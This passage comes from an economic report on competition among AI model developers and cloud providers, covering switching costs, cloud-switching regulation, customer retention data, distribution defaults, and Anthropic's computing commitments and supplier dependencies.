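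Such answers may understate the effect of egress fees, because a customer that gives up after looking at the engineering work never prices the transfer. The fees also matter more to companies that want to use more than one cloud at once (multihoming), since they pay repeatedly to keep data synchronized. One customer put that cost at ten times the fee for leaving altogether. Egress fees may therefore discourage multihoming more than they discourage leaving.

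Many customers also promise to spend a minimum amount with one provider in return for a discount. *Cloud services market study final report* (2023), from Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, warned that the structure of these discounts could encourage customers to put all or most of their work on one cloud. The CMA later found that such agreements were widespread and did influence where customers placed their work, but that rivals could profitably compete against them, and it concluded that they did not harm competition. Discounts are therefore a weak source of lasting power, because a rival can match a discount much more easily than it can replace years of engineering.

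### Rules that make leaving cheaper

Governments can also reduce switching costs by law. Since January 2024, the EU's Data Act has limited cloud providers' switching fees to their own costs, and it bans the fees from January 12, 2027. According to the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*, IBM planned to follow this timetable for EU customers but not to offer its at-cost rate to customers in the UK, where the law did not apply. AWS, Microsoft and Google waived fees for departing customers in 2024. Hogg and Bulla attribute the waivers to the coming EU rules and pressure from the US Federal Trade Commission.

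In 2025, the CMA's investigators recommended that it consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let it impose binding rules on them. The CMA accepted voluntary changes instead. According to its *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), both companies agreed to waive egress fees for UK customers for at least 180 days once a customer decides to move even one service. The companies also agreed to reduce fees for using several clouds, connect their data centers directly to rivals' and give competitors a way to request technical information.

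Critics doubted that this would be enough. An executive at Civo, a smaller cloud provider, warned that voluntary commitments are difficult to enforce (The Stack, *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*). By October, AWS and Microsoft had dropped the switching fees and begun connecting their data centers to rivals', starting with Google's (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud switching*). But customers still could not manage logins or move systems between clouds as easily as the CMA wanted. On November 19 it began collecting evidence about the tools for doing so, according to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026). It plans another review in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a full investigation.

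The CMA is also looking at Microsoft's complementary assets. In October it proposed strategic market status for the company's business software, and it expects to decide by February 2027. It wants to examine how Microsoft licenses software to rival cloud providers and whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft replied that its products are open and work with other companies' products.

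The EU took a stronger step on December 8, 2026, when it made AWS and Azure the first cloud services subject to its Digital Markets Act, a law for large companies that control access to customers. The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* cites the companies' proprietary technical features, which make it hard for businesses to leave. The two companies have six months to comply. Kirkwood notes that the law requires them to let customers move data continuously and in real time, but that few of its other provisions were written for cloud services.

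It is too early to tell whether any of this will raise the switching rate, but the regulators' shift from fees to logins and technical features fits the evidence that engineering work is a larger cost than fees. Easier switching can have a drawback. Xu and colleagues show that a developer forced by law to be fully open may give up on keeping its customers and charge them more at the start. Some customers would then invest less in adapting the AI model, even though openness had made adapting it cheaper.

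### What an AI customer would have to move

The costs of switching AI developers are more like the engineering costs of switching cloud providers than the costs of moving data between them. A business that connects its software to a model usually keeps its documents and databases elsewhere and sends the model only the text needed for each request, so it has no large archive to transfer if it changes developers. It does have to rewrite instructions, repeat its tests, retrain staff and perhaps obtain new security approvals.

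A buyer can also switch suppliers one task at a time, and some cloud tools make this easier. Amazon's *Delivering good outcomes for UK customers* (2026) describes a gateway that sends requests to models from different developers without a separate integration for each. Even with a gateway, a new model may not follow the buyer's existing instructions as well as the old one did.

Some AI products store things that customers would miss if they switched developers, such as an agent's memory of past work, a company's conversation history or a version of a closed model trained on the company's examples. For these customers, switching is more like leaving a cloud provider.

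A customer that stays with one developer still has to adapt to each new model, so its switching cost is only the extra cost of moving to a rival. If testing the developer's next model would cost $300,000 and moving to a rival's would cost $500,000, the switching cost is $200,000. For a customer that spends $1 million a year, that supports a premium of about 7% over three years, rather than the 17% implied by the full $500,000. Coding agents may reduce the switching cost further. The CMA expects them to cut the engineering work of changing clouds "at least to a degree", and they could do the same for software built around a particular model.

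The other big difference between AI and cloud computing is growth. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly use on OpenRouter rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026. That is about 29-fold growth per year, compared with nearly 30% a year for UK cloud spending. OpenRouter is too small to represent the whole AI market, but even much slower growth would make new demand far larger than the demand suppliers already have.

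Rapid growth also makes a fixed switching cost smaller relative to the bill. If the company in the first example would pay the rival $1 million in the first year, $3 million in the second and $9 million in the third, a $500,000 switching cost would support a premium of only about 4%. This would apply to a customer that sends the same kind of request more often, since it has no more to rebuild than before. But a customer that puts a developer's agents into ten more departments has ten more sets of instructions, tests and permissions to replace, so its switching cost grows along with its bill.

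## Do businesses stay with their AI model supplier?

Less than 1% of UK cloud customers change provider each year. The evidence about AI models is more scattered. Investors have surveyed buyers, OpenRouter and the payments company Ramp have published what businesses spend, and Anthropic had to describe its contracts and revenue before selling shares to the public. These sources cover different customers, and the spending records come mostly from young technology companies, which can change supplier most easily.

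### Surveys of buyers

The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 40% of businesses' spending on AI models in 2025 and OpenAI 27%. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey for a rival firm, Andreessen Horowitz, that put OpenAI's share at about 56%. Each firm has invested in the company it ranked first.

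The two firms also asked different people. Menlo surveyed about 500 decision-makers at US companies. Andreessen Horowitz's survey covered 100 senior managers at very large companies, 88% of which had annual revenue above $1 billion. It excluded start-ups that make AI coding tools, although programming was one of Anthropic's strongest markets. An outside company ran the survey but did not choose the respondents at random.

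Wang and colleagues checked their ranking against a separate panel of about 1,000 medium-sized and large companies. About 85% of them used OpenAI's models and 55% used Anthropic's. This supports the claim that OpenAI had more large customers, but not that it received 56% of their spending on AI models.

### Records of spending

OpenRouter compared spending by about 120,000 businesses on the two developers' models. Anthropic's share fell from three-quarters at the start of 2026 to about half by September. The Wall Street Journal reported the analysis, which 凤凰网's *AI价格战升温* (2026) summarizes in Chinese.

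A company can keep its customers and still lose share in a growing market, but growth alone can't explain a fall this large. Suppose the two companies' combined sales on OpenRouter tripled from 100 units to 300. Anthropic's sales would have doubled from 75 units to 150, so it might have kept every customer it had. OpenAI's would have risen from 25 units to 150, giving it 125 of the 200 new units, or 63%. If combined sales grew by less than half, Anthropic's sales shrank. The published figures are shares, so we can't tell from them which of these happened. Either way, Anthropic's existing customers did not give it an advantage in winning new work.

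Because OpenRouter serves mainly start-ups, its figures probably exaggerate how fast the whole market moves.

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, has a broader sample. Its index covers more than 85,000 US businesses and counts a business as a customer if it makes any payment to an AI company during the month, as Benaich explains in *AI adoption in 2026* (2026). The sample still leans toward technology companies, and it misses many large enterprises that manage their expenses elsewhere, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, a Ukrainian report on the summer's figures. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, gives the October figures and the change from September:

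| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| May | 41% | 39% |
| July | almost 44% | almost 40% |
| September | 43.7% | 40.6% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

By this measure Anthropic led throughout. But Ramp's spending data show that in mid-September businesses spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time since December. Anthropic regained a narrow lead by the end of that week.

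The two measures can disagree because a few businesses do most of the spending. Ramp's economist, Kharazian, reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. The median business in that top 1% spends $10,200 on AI per employee per month, compared with $16.32 for the median business overall. A dental practice with one subscription counts as much toward Anthropic's 44.8% as a software company that spends several million dollars.

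The index also counts a business that pays both developers as a customer of each. In October, 56.8% of businesses paid for some AI product, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both. That minimum is about half of all the businesses that bought AI and about 64% of Anthropic's customers. These businesses had added a supplier without dropping one, but any of them could move most of its work to OpenAI and still count as an Anthropic customer.

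Anthropic gained customers in October, but spending on its tokens rose by only 0.5%, compared with 2.1% for OpenAI. Use may have grown faster than spending, because the average price of a million tokens fell by 21% in a month. The share of businesses paying SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, rose from 4.1% to 6.3%, and Kharazian expects the company to push prices down further.

### What Anthropic told investors

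Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80% of it from businesses that pay according to use. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* that much of this revenue comes without a long-term commitment, and that contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice.

Anthropic has tried to change this by offering lower prices to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a non-cancellable minimum spend. At the end of June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than two months of sales at the third quarter's rate. It had also promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, much of which it must pay for whether or not its customers stay.

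According to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026), the prospectus also shows that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models that are six months old or less. At first sight, this suggests that Anthropic would lose most of its business within months if it stopped improving its models.

Growth accounts for much of that figure, however. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Together with the first-half total, this implies first-quarter revenue of about $4.7 billion. If every first-quarter customer had kept spending the same amount on the same model, and only additional spending had gone to newer ones, models less than six months old would still have earned 72% of third-quarter revenue.

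Customers also have reasons to upgrade that don't involve comparing suppliers. Anthropic retires older models, including ones that customers have built their work around, and its newer models can be cheaper to use. It told investors that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, 2026). A customer who moves from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 adds to the share of revenue from new models without changing suppliers.

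Another number in the prospectus, net revenue retention, seems to be a sign of strong loyalty. It compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier, counting those who left as spending nothing. *Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an analysis written by ChatGPT that cites the filing's page numbers, reports that Anthropic's was about 900% at the end of September. If that is right, customers from a year earlier were together spending nine times as much.

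But a company can reach 900% while losing many customers. If 100 customers each spent $1 last year and 30 of them left, the other 70 would need to spend only about $13 each this year to reach it. The largest customers also dominate the measure, and Anthropic had the leading coding models for much of the year it covers. The figure is good evidence that existing customers supplied much of Anthropic's growth, but weaker evidence that they would have stayed with an inferior model.

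### Customers who moved for a lower price

By June 2026, American companies were entering a "sticker shock phase" over the cost of AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). OpenAI cut its prices that summer, giving these companies a cheaper alternative.

Retool, which makes a platform for building business software, switched back and forth between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models early in the year. Its founder, David Hsu, said GPT-5.6 was a major reason the company now mainly uses OpenAI. He estimates that this costs about 20% less than using Anthropic's models. He also objected to Anthropic's 30-day data rule for Fable 5, which conflicted with Retool's promises to its customers.

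Hsu's estimate suggests that changing supplier cost Retool less than a fifth of its annual bill, assuming the company planned one year ahead and moved only to save money. The cost could have been higher if the data rule mattered a great deal to Retool, but it was probably low because the company had already been using both suppliers.

Reevo, which sells AI software for sales teams, was also moving work from Anthropic to OpenAI. Its chief executive, David Zhu, wanted to cut costs and depend less on any one developer. He said his preference might change again, so Anthropic could win the work back about as easily as it lost it. Two larger software companies, Rippling and Replit, also moved to OpenAI to save money, according to 김 (2026), in *최대 40% 할인 제안"···오픈AI 파격 공세에 앤트로픽 고객 뺏기나*. OpenAI was offering business customers discounts of up to 30% (40% in the headline) and free use of its coding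 tool.

These cases show that companies can move, but not how many do, since journalists writing about a price war look for companies that have switched. The same Wall Street Journal story included a customer that stayed, the video game start-up ReadyM, which often needs the most capable models and prefers Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Its co-founder queued for an Anthropic event, hoping to discuss how to lower the bill.

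### The contest over discounts

Large customers commit to spending millions of dollars a year in return for a discount. According to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*, Anthropic was strict with those who used up the tokens they had bought, which gave OpenAI an opening to be more flexible. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives details from the report, which came from managers at three software companies that buy from both developers. They said that Anthropic ended the discount when a customer reached its contract limit, and the customer then had to negotiate a new agreement or pay more.

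A customer that has used more than it planned has probably built a lot around Claude, so it would lose more by leaving than a customer still deciding what to buy. Anthropic was charging the higher price to the customers least able to refuse it, as a supplier with market power does.

By late November, Anthropic was making generous offers of its own. Some of its biggest buyers could get over 30% off, and credits sometimes reached $2,000 per user, according to Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Is Offering 30% Discounts to Win Bigger AI Budgets*. To get the best rates, a customer had to prove that it spent a set share of its AI budget with Anthropic.

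Anthropic's new discounts were partly meant to sell newer products to people who don't write code, so it had not necessarily abandoned its earlier policy. But the condition about budgets suggests it was worried about customers dividing their work between suppliers. OpenAI was already offering similar discounts, so Anthropic's were unlikely to keep customers for long.

Some buyers are trying to avoid dependence before it develops. In *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, the research firm Forrester advises Anthropic's customers to resist long-term contracts. Xu and colleagues' model of how customers become attached to a supplier leaves out this kind of foresight. If many buyers follow the advice, developers will find it harder to turn a temporary lead into a lasting position.

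### Loyalty to a supplier or to the best model

A company that has bought Claude for two years may be loyal to Anthropic, or it may buy whichever model it thinks is best and have picked Claude each time. Anthropic earns the same revenue from both kinds of customer while it leads, and can tell them apart only when a rival's model does better.

The third quarter of 2026 was a partial test of whether customers stay when a supplier's models fall behind. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had fallen behind in practical quality, citing users' dislike of several Opus models, the data rule for Fable, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic's quarterly revenue still grew by 45%, so new business more than made up for any customers it lost. But revenue had more than doubled in the previous quarter, and growth slowed as customer spending on OpenAI's models through OpenRouter caught up with spending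 on Anthropic's. This is consistent with customers keeping their existing systems on Claude while giving more of their new projects to whichever developer offers the best value.

The test was only partial because Anthropic was still at the frontier. Fable 5 was one of the two highest-scoring models on the Intelligence Index in July, and some customers left because of its price or the data rule rather than its ability. The quarter therefore shows how customers respond when a rival offers a better deal. They might leave faster if a rival had a clearly better model.

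The best evidence that businesses stay with their supplier comes from a survey of large companies. Wang and colleagues found that 75% of Anthropic's customers had a recent model (Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5) in production, while 46% of OpenAI's customers had GPT-5.2. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because GPT-5.2 had been available for less than two months when the results were published. Many of OpenAI's customers kept older models because those still worked well enough. Wang and colleagues conclude that switching costs are rising and that early suppliers have an advantage.

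Customers like these want to keep a system that works. They didn't move to OpenAI's own newer models, so they probably wouldn't have switched to a slightly better model from a rival either. Their supplier can fall behind without losing them, at least until it retires the model they use and they have to test a replacement anyway. A developer that frequently retires models therefore gives its most settled customers more occasions to leave.

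PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a June note for investors, makes a stronger case that businesses stay with their supplier. It estimates that benchmark leads have a half-life of six to 12 months but argues that switching costs do not fade in the same way. Companies have built Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into their compliance procedures and the automated systems they use to test and release software, so switching would involve more than replacing the model.

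OpenAI's gains since June weaken this argument more for start-ups than for large companies, many of which are missing from Ramp's and OpenRouter's data. Retool and Reevo had little trouble moving, but a bank that has obtained security approval for Claude Code and trained thousands of programmers to use it might take much longer. However, a supplier can have many customers who haven't built their systems around its tools. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports an August survey in which only 38% of companies using Anthropic's platform for running AI agents made it their main one.

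### How long a position outlasts a lead

A developer that loses its lead will probably lose new work first, then its share of existing customers' spending, and finally the customers themselves. How quickly this happens depends on who the customers are.

Start-ups and other flexible buyers switch suppliers within months. On OpenRouter, Anthropic's sales fell from three times OpenAI's to about the same in roughly eight months, so the ratio halved about every five months. If that continued from an even split, Anthropic would have a third of the two companies' combined sales after five more months and a sixth after a year. This is an illustration rather than a forecast. Anthropic had the capability lead for part of those eight months, so its sales could fall faster once it has lost that lead. It also began releasing cheaper models in late September, which could slow or reverse the decline.

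Large companies take longer to switch. Managers surveyed by Wang and colleagues said that Anthropic's models had been improving rapidly at programming and data analysis since the second half of 2024, yet OpenAI still received more than half of their spending in January 2026, though its share was falling. This suggests that a developer that falls behind in an important use might keep most of its large customers' spending for roughly a year. The estimate is uncertain because OpenAI still led in some uses and the survey's sponsor had a stake in OpenAI. Contracts that commit customers to a minimum spend could extend that period, but at the end of June they covered little of Anthropic's expected revenue.

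Businesses can remain customers of a supplier even as their spending shifts to a competitor. The share of Ramp's businesses paying Anthropic rose from 41% in May to 44.8% in October, even as OpenAI caught up in spending. A developer that had lost its capability lead could therefore still reach many companies and ask them to accept terms that are easy to meet. More demanding terms would be harder to impose, because customers who already pay two suppliers can move the affected work to the other without closing an account.

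## Who owns the sales channels and computers that AI developers depend on?

Teece's argument implies that when rivals can match an AI model, most of the profit goes to whoever owns the other things customers need. The two most important are a way to reach users and the computers that train and run the model. Google owns both. Anthropic rents its computers and makes almost half its sales through cloud companies that offer competing models.

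### What a default is worth

A default is the product people get if they make no choice, such as the search engine that comes with a new browser. Google spends about $26 billion a year to be the default on browsers and Android devices. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues tested the effect of being the default in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), a field experiment with users of Google and Microsoft's Bing.

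Their model allows for four reasons why people stay with a default. It may be better, people may underrate the alternative, switching may be a nuisance, or they may never think about it. The share of users who end up with the alternative is

(1 − φ) × S(q − c)

Here φ is the fraction of users who never reconsider. For everyone else, q is how much better they believe the alternative is (negative if they think it is worse), and c is the inconvenience of switching, spread over the time they expect to use the alternative. S is the fraction of these users who would choose the alternative at that value of q − c.

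In spring 2024, the researchers recruited Americans who used Chrome or Microsoft's Edge browser on a computer, and recorded their searches for about two months. Of the 1,461 people who stayed to the end, nearly all had started as Google users. The researchers assigned these Google users to groups at random:

| What the researchers did | How Google users responded |
|---|---|
| Asked them to pick a default and showed them how to set it | 1.2% chose Bing |
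| Paid them $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose again | 58% switched, and 33% of those kept Bing |
| Paid them $10 to make Bing their default for two days, then left them alone | 81% accepted, and 46% of those still used Bing after two months |

Almost nobody chose Bing when switching was easy, so the nuisance of switching was not what kept people on Google. But about 19% of everyone offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks chose to keep using it afterward, and most of them said it was better than they had expected. In the third group, about 37% of those offered the money were still using Bing two months later. The gap between 19% and 37% roughly measures inertia. The exit survey also points to inertia, since 42% of the people in that group who stayed on Bing had forgotten to switch back or hadn't bothered, while 38% said they preferred it.

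From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that switching costs are negligible but that 34% of users never reconsider their default. If every user paid attention and knew how good both products were, Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24%. Google would keep 76%, so real preferences explain most of its share. Making Bing the default on every browser would raise its share by 39 percentage points, to half the market, even though many of its users would strongly prefer Google. A screen asking Chrome users to choose a search engine would add only 1.3 points, because they would still underrate Bing.

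Small differences in quality had little effect. The researchers secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on each page for some participants. Bing's share fell by 3.4 points, which was too small to distinguish from chance, although the true effect could have been as large as 9 points.

Defaults should matter even more between equally good AI models, since fewer users would have a reason to switch. But the experiment covered only searches on computers by people who take paid surveys. Hundreds of millions of people also sought out ChatGPT when no phone or browser included it.

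Bundling, or including one product in the price of another, gives a seller a similar advantage. If an employer's office software already includes an AI assistant, the employer has reason to buy an independent one that costs $20 per employee per month only if it is worth at least $20 more than the included one.

### Who holds AI's channels

Google can promote its Gemini models through Android phones, the Chrome browser and Workspace, its email and office software. Microsoft can promote its Copilot assistant through Windows and Office. Meta can promote its own assistant through WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. In January 2026, Meta barred rival general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's service for businesses, a ban that European regulators challenged.

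Apple owns the iPhone but relies partly on other companies' models. It connected Siri, its voice assistant, to ChatGPT in 2024, and in January 2026 it announced that the next generation of its own models would be based on Gemini. A developer that supplies Apple reaches a huge number of people, but Apple decides what they see and can switch suppliers again.

Courts can weaken these positions. In September 2025, a US judge barred Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome or the Gemini app, but still allowed it to pay for default placement. If the results of the search experiment apply here, the payments matter more than the exclusivity, because a default works mainly by keeping people from trying alternatives.

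Owning a sales channel does not guarantee that people will use the products sold through it. In January 2026, Microsoft reported 15 million paid seats for the Office version of Copilot, against more than 450 million for the business editions of Office. After two years on sale, Copilot had reached about 3% of the people Microsoft could most easily sell it to. Actual use is probably lower, since a seat is a license that an employer has bought, whether or not anyone opens the program. Because Copilot cost extra, these figures are better evidence of the value of a sales channel than of the value of being a free default.

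Anthropic and OpenAI own no major operating system or office suite, yet each received payments from over 40% of the businesses in Ramp's October index. Buyers evidently look beyond the AI tools bundled with their software when the work is valuable enough. Defaults probably matter more for routine summarizing and translation, because few people would bother to compare models for those tasks.

### Selling through three competitors

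Anthropic has made up for its lack of sales channels by selling through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Each runs a cloud marketplace where businesses can buy Claude through their existing cloud accounts instead of setting up a new supplier. Anthropic told investors that no single company could easily copy this reach, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese account of a Reuters report on the confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus.

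Sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. In the first half of 2026, cloud marketplaces supplied 48%, or about $7.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). The share has nearly stopped rising, so Anthropic's direct sales have recently grown almost as fast as its sales through the clouds.

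In 2025 Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million for distribution, or 16 cents per dollar of sales. Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue because it still sets the price and takes responsibility for the service. OpenAI has told its own investors that this practice inflates Anthropic's figures by billions of dollars.

Anthropic also gives cloud providers information and some control over its cash. They can see its prices and commercial terms, and Anthropic warned investors that this could affect how hard they promote Claude and how much computing capacity they provide. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of it.

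Selling through three clouds helps Anthropic reach more customers and protects it from losing all its marketplace sales because of one partner's decision. But few businesses change cloud provider, so each cloud still controls the easiest way to sell to its customers. The marketplaces also list rival models next to Claude, and customers can try one without signing a new contract, which makes them easier for Anthropic to lose.

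### How computing scale protects a seller

Large developers can spread the cost of training over more sales. If a model costs $1 billion to train and customers use 1,000 trillion tokens before the developer replaces it, training adds $1 to the cost of each million tokens. A rival that spends the same but sells a tenth as much has to recover $10 per million. If their models are equally good, the larger seller could charge a price too low for the smaller one to survive.

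Computing costs can fall quickly relative to revenue as a developer grows. Parekh reports that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, explains that revenue grew faster than the cost of capacity Anthropic had already committed to buy.

The trend reversed in the third quarter, when Anthropic's computing costs were 58% of revenue (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). Anthropic needed more capacity than its long-term contracts supplied, so it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing capacity. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year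 contracts. Anthropic did not publish the difference. If short-term capacity cost 50% more, buying the same capacity under multi-year contracts would have saved about $1.7 billion in the quarter, three times the $567 million operating loss.

Reserved capacity also keeps a service running when demand jumps. Without it, a developer may have to turn customers away, as Moonshot AI did after releasing Kimi K3. During a shortage, customers may choose a developer that can answer their requests over a rival with an equally good, cheaper model, but this advantage ends when the shortage does.

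### What fixed bills do when revenue falls

Long contracts for computing become dangerous if demand is lower than expected. Suppose a developer has $100 in revenue and spends $60 on computing and $25 on everything else, leaving a $15 profit. The table compares a developer that must pay the full $60 regardless of how much computing it uses with one that pays only for what it uses. For simplicity, all the computing serves customers, and the first developer has room to serve 20% more of them.

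| Change | Profit with a fixed computing bill | Profit when paying by use |
|---|---|---|
| None | $15 | $15 |
| Customers use 20% more | $35 | $23 |
| Customers use 20% less | −$5 | $7 |
| Same use, prices fall 20% | −$5 | −$5 |

A fixed computing bill makes good and bad years more extreme. But a flexible contract doesn't protect a developer from falling model prices, because serving the same number of tokens takes the same computers. Commoditization would therefore hurt even a developer that buys computing cautiously, unless the cost of running models fell as fast as their price.

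Anthropic is already experiencing a mild version of the situation in the last row. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Greater use more than made up for this.

The first version of Anthropic's prospectus implied commitments of roughly $800 billion. The November amendment put the total at $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

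AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's spending commitments comes from agreements that include a right to cancel or depend on conditions not yet met. The minimums for the three big clouds are firmer. Whether or not it uses the capacity, Anthropic owes Google a minimum of $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). Much of Anthropic's own revenue comes from customers who have made no such commitment.

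Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion under its computing commitments in the year from October 2026. If revenue stayed at the third quarter's pace, it would total $67.8 billion over that year. Other costs were running at about $23 billion a year, excluding a one-time charge for matching employees' donations, so the shortfall would be about $25 billion.

Anthropic could cover that easily. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its share sale in November raised about $79 billion before fees, from 956 million shares at the $83 price that Anthropic (2026) announced. After the first year, the bills rise to an average of about $114 billion a year through 2030, because nearly half of the $895.4 billion is due before the end of that year. If revenue and other costs stayed flat and Anthropic cancelled nothing, its money would last until about mid-2030. If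 revenue immediately fell by a third, it would last until about mid-2029.

These dates are rough, since Anthropic pays some of its other costs in shares rather than cash, and it would surely cut spending or raise money before it ran out of cash. They show that Anthropic could survive several bad years but can't stop growing for long. A safety rule that drives away a tenth of its sales costs it almost all of that revenue, because its computing bill stays the same.

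OpenAI has a similar problem. In November 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. The company later gave investors a lower target of about $600 billion in computing spending by 2030. Google can pay for its computers out of advertising profits, so it could tolerate weak AI sales for much longer.

### Is computing capacity separate from a capability lead?

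A developer that stopped trying to lead would need far less computing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.0 billion, about 55% of its revenue, on computing and infrastructure. Kahn reports that serving tokens to customers cost $2.4 billion, or about a quarter of that spending. Most of the remaining $6.6 billion presumably went on research and training new models.

Computing capacity is hard to treat as a substitute for a capability lead. Anthropic buys most of its capacity to build better models, and a rival with much more could run more experiments, train larger models and eventually pull ahead. If a developer's models are only as good as its rivals', capacity protects it only while customers can't get enough computing or while its larger sales let it charge less.

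AI-assisted research strengthens the connection between computing power and capability, because the chips that serve customers can also run AI systems that help design the next model. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is for its AI to improve its successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Anthropic said in November that it "may imminently meet" its safety framework's definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. If Anthropic is right, extra computing power will increase capability faster than before.

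A developer could in principle keep enough computing capacity to serve its customers while staying a few months behind the leader. It would avoid most of its research spending and contribute less to the race for more capable AI. But Anthropic has signed contracts for the capacity it needs to compete at the frontier, and it would still have to pay for much of that capacity if it fell back. It could resell some, if its contracts allow that, but the most likely buyers would be the rivals it hoped to slow down.

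### Suppliers that are also investors and rivals

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computers to Anthropic, own shares in it, sell its models and buy them for their own products. They also develop competing AI. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about its business that help them compete with it.

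Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic give them little formal control. Anthropic's agreements limit Amazon to 12% of the company and Google to 14.99%, although each investor can waive its own limit. Anthropic says its business partners are the main holders of a class of stock that normally carries no vote.

Conditions on future funding give suppliers more leverage. Zinner reports that Google has offered up to $20 billion in further financing if Anthropic meets revenue targets and conditions in certain computing contracts. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion, in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Both offers reward Anthropic for growing and do not make it easier for the company to sell less or train more slowly for the sake of safety.

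Broadcom, which supplies chips, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes (a form of debt) from Anthropic in place of rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that Anthropic can't draw this money as cash. The interest rate is 9% a year, or 13% on notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement, and the interest is added to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic deferred $1 billion of rent this way for five years, it would owe $1.56 billion at the lower rate. The arrangement helps with a temporary shortage of cash but makes a long decline more expensive.

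SpaceXAI, which sells a competing model, Grok, is the supplier that could leave most easily. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion through 2029. At full capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, it will pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. That is more than the combined annual average of its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. From early 2027, either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could then cut a large expense if demand falls, but a competitor could also withdraw a large part of Anthropic's computing capacity.

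Anthropic has reduced its dependence on any single supplier. It spent years building software that assigns work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it can move some tasks if one supplier raises prices or delivers late. It is also setting up dedicated data centers through Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide the buildings and power and Anthropic leases the computers. This gives it more control than renting from a cloud company. But Anthropic still depends on Google. Parekh counts about $161 billion of five-year leases for computers built around Google's own chips.

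The suppliers depend on Anthropic too. Its minimum commitment to Amazon equals about 19% of the $578 billion in future business that Amazon's cloud division had under contract at the end of September. Amazon would lose sales, marketplace fees and the value of its investment in Anthropic if it denied Anthropic the computers it needs. Amazon is therefore unlikely to act openly against Anthropic, but it could still favor its own AI products when computing capacity is scarce.

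A customer this large could ask for something in return, such as stricter security in every data center that holds its models. That could spread a safety practice to companies that also run rivals' models, whether or not Claude was the best model. But Anthropic had the most leverage before it signed. It can end the Google and Amazon contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the problem, so it can't threaten to leave if a supplier refuses a demand that isn't already in the contract.

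## Do developer tools and open protocols give their makers lasting control?

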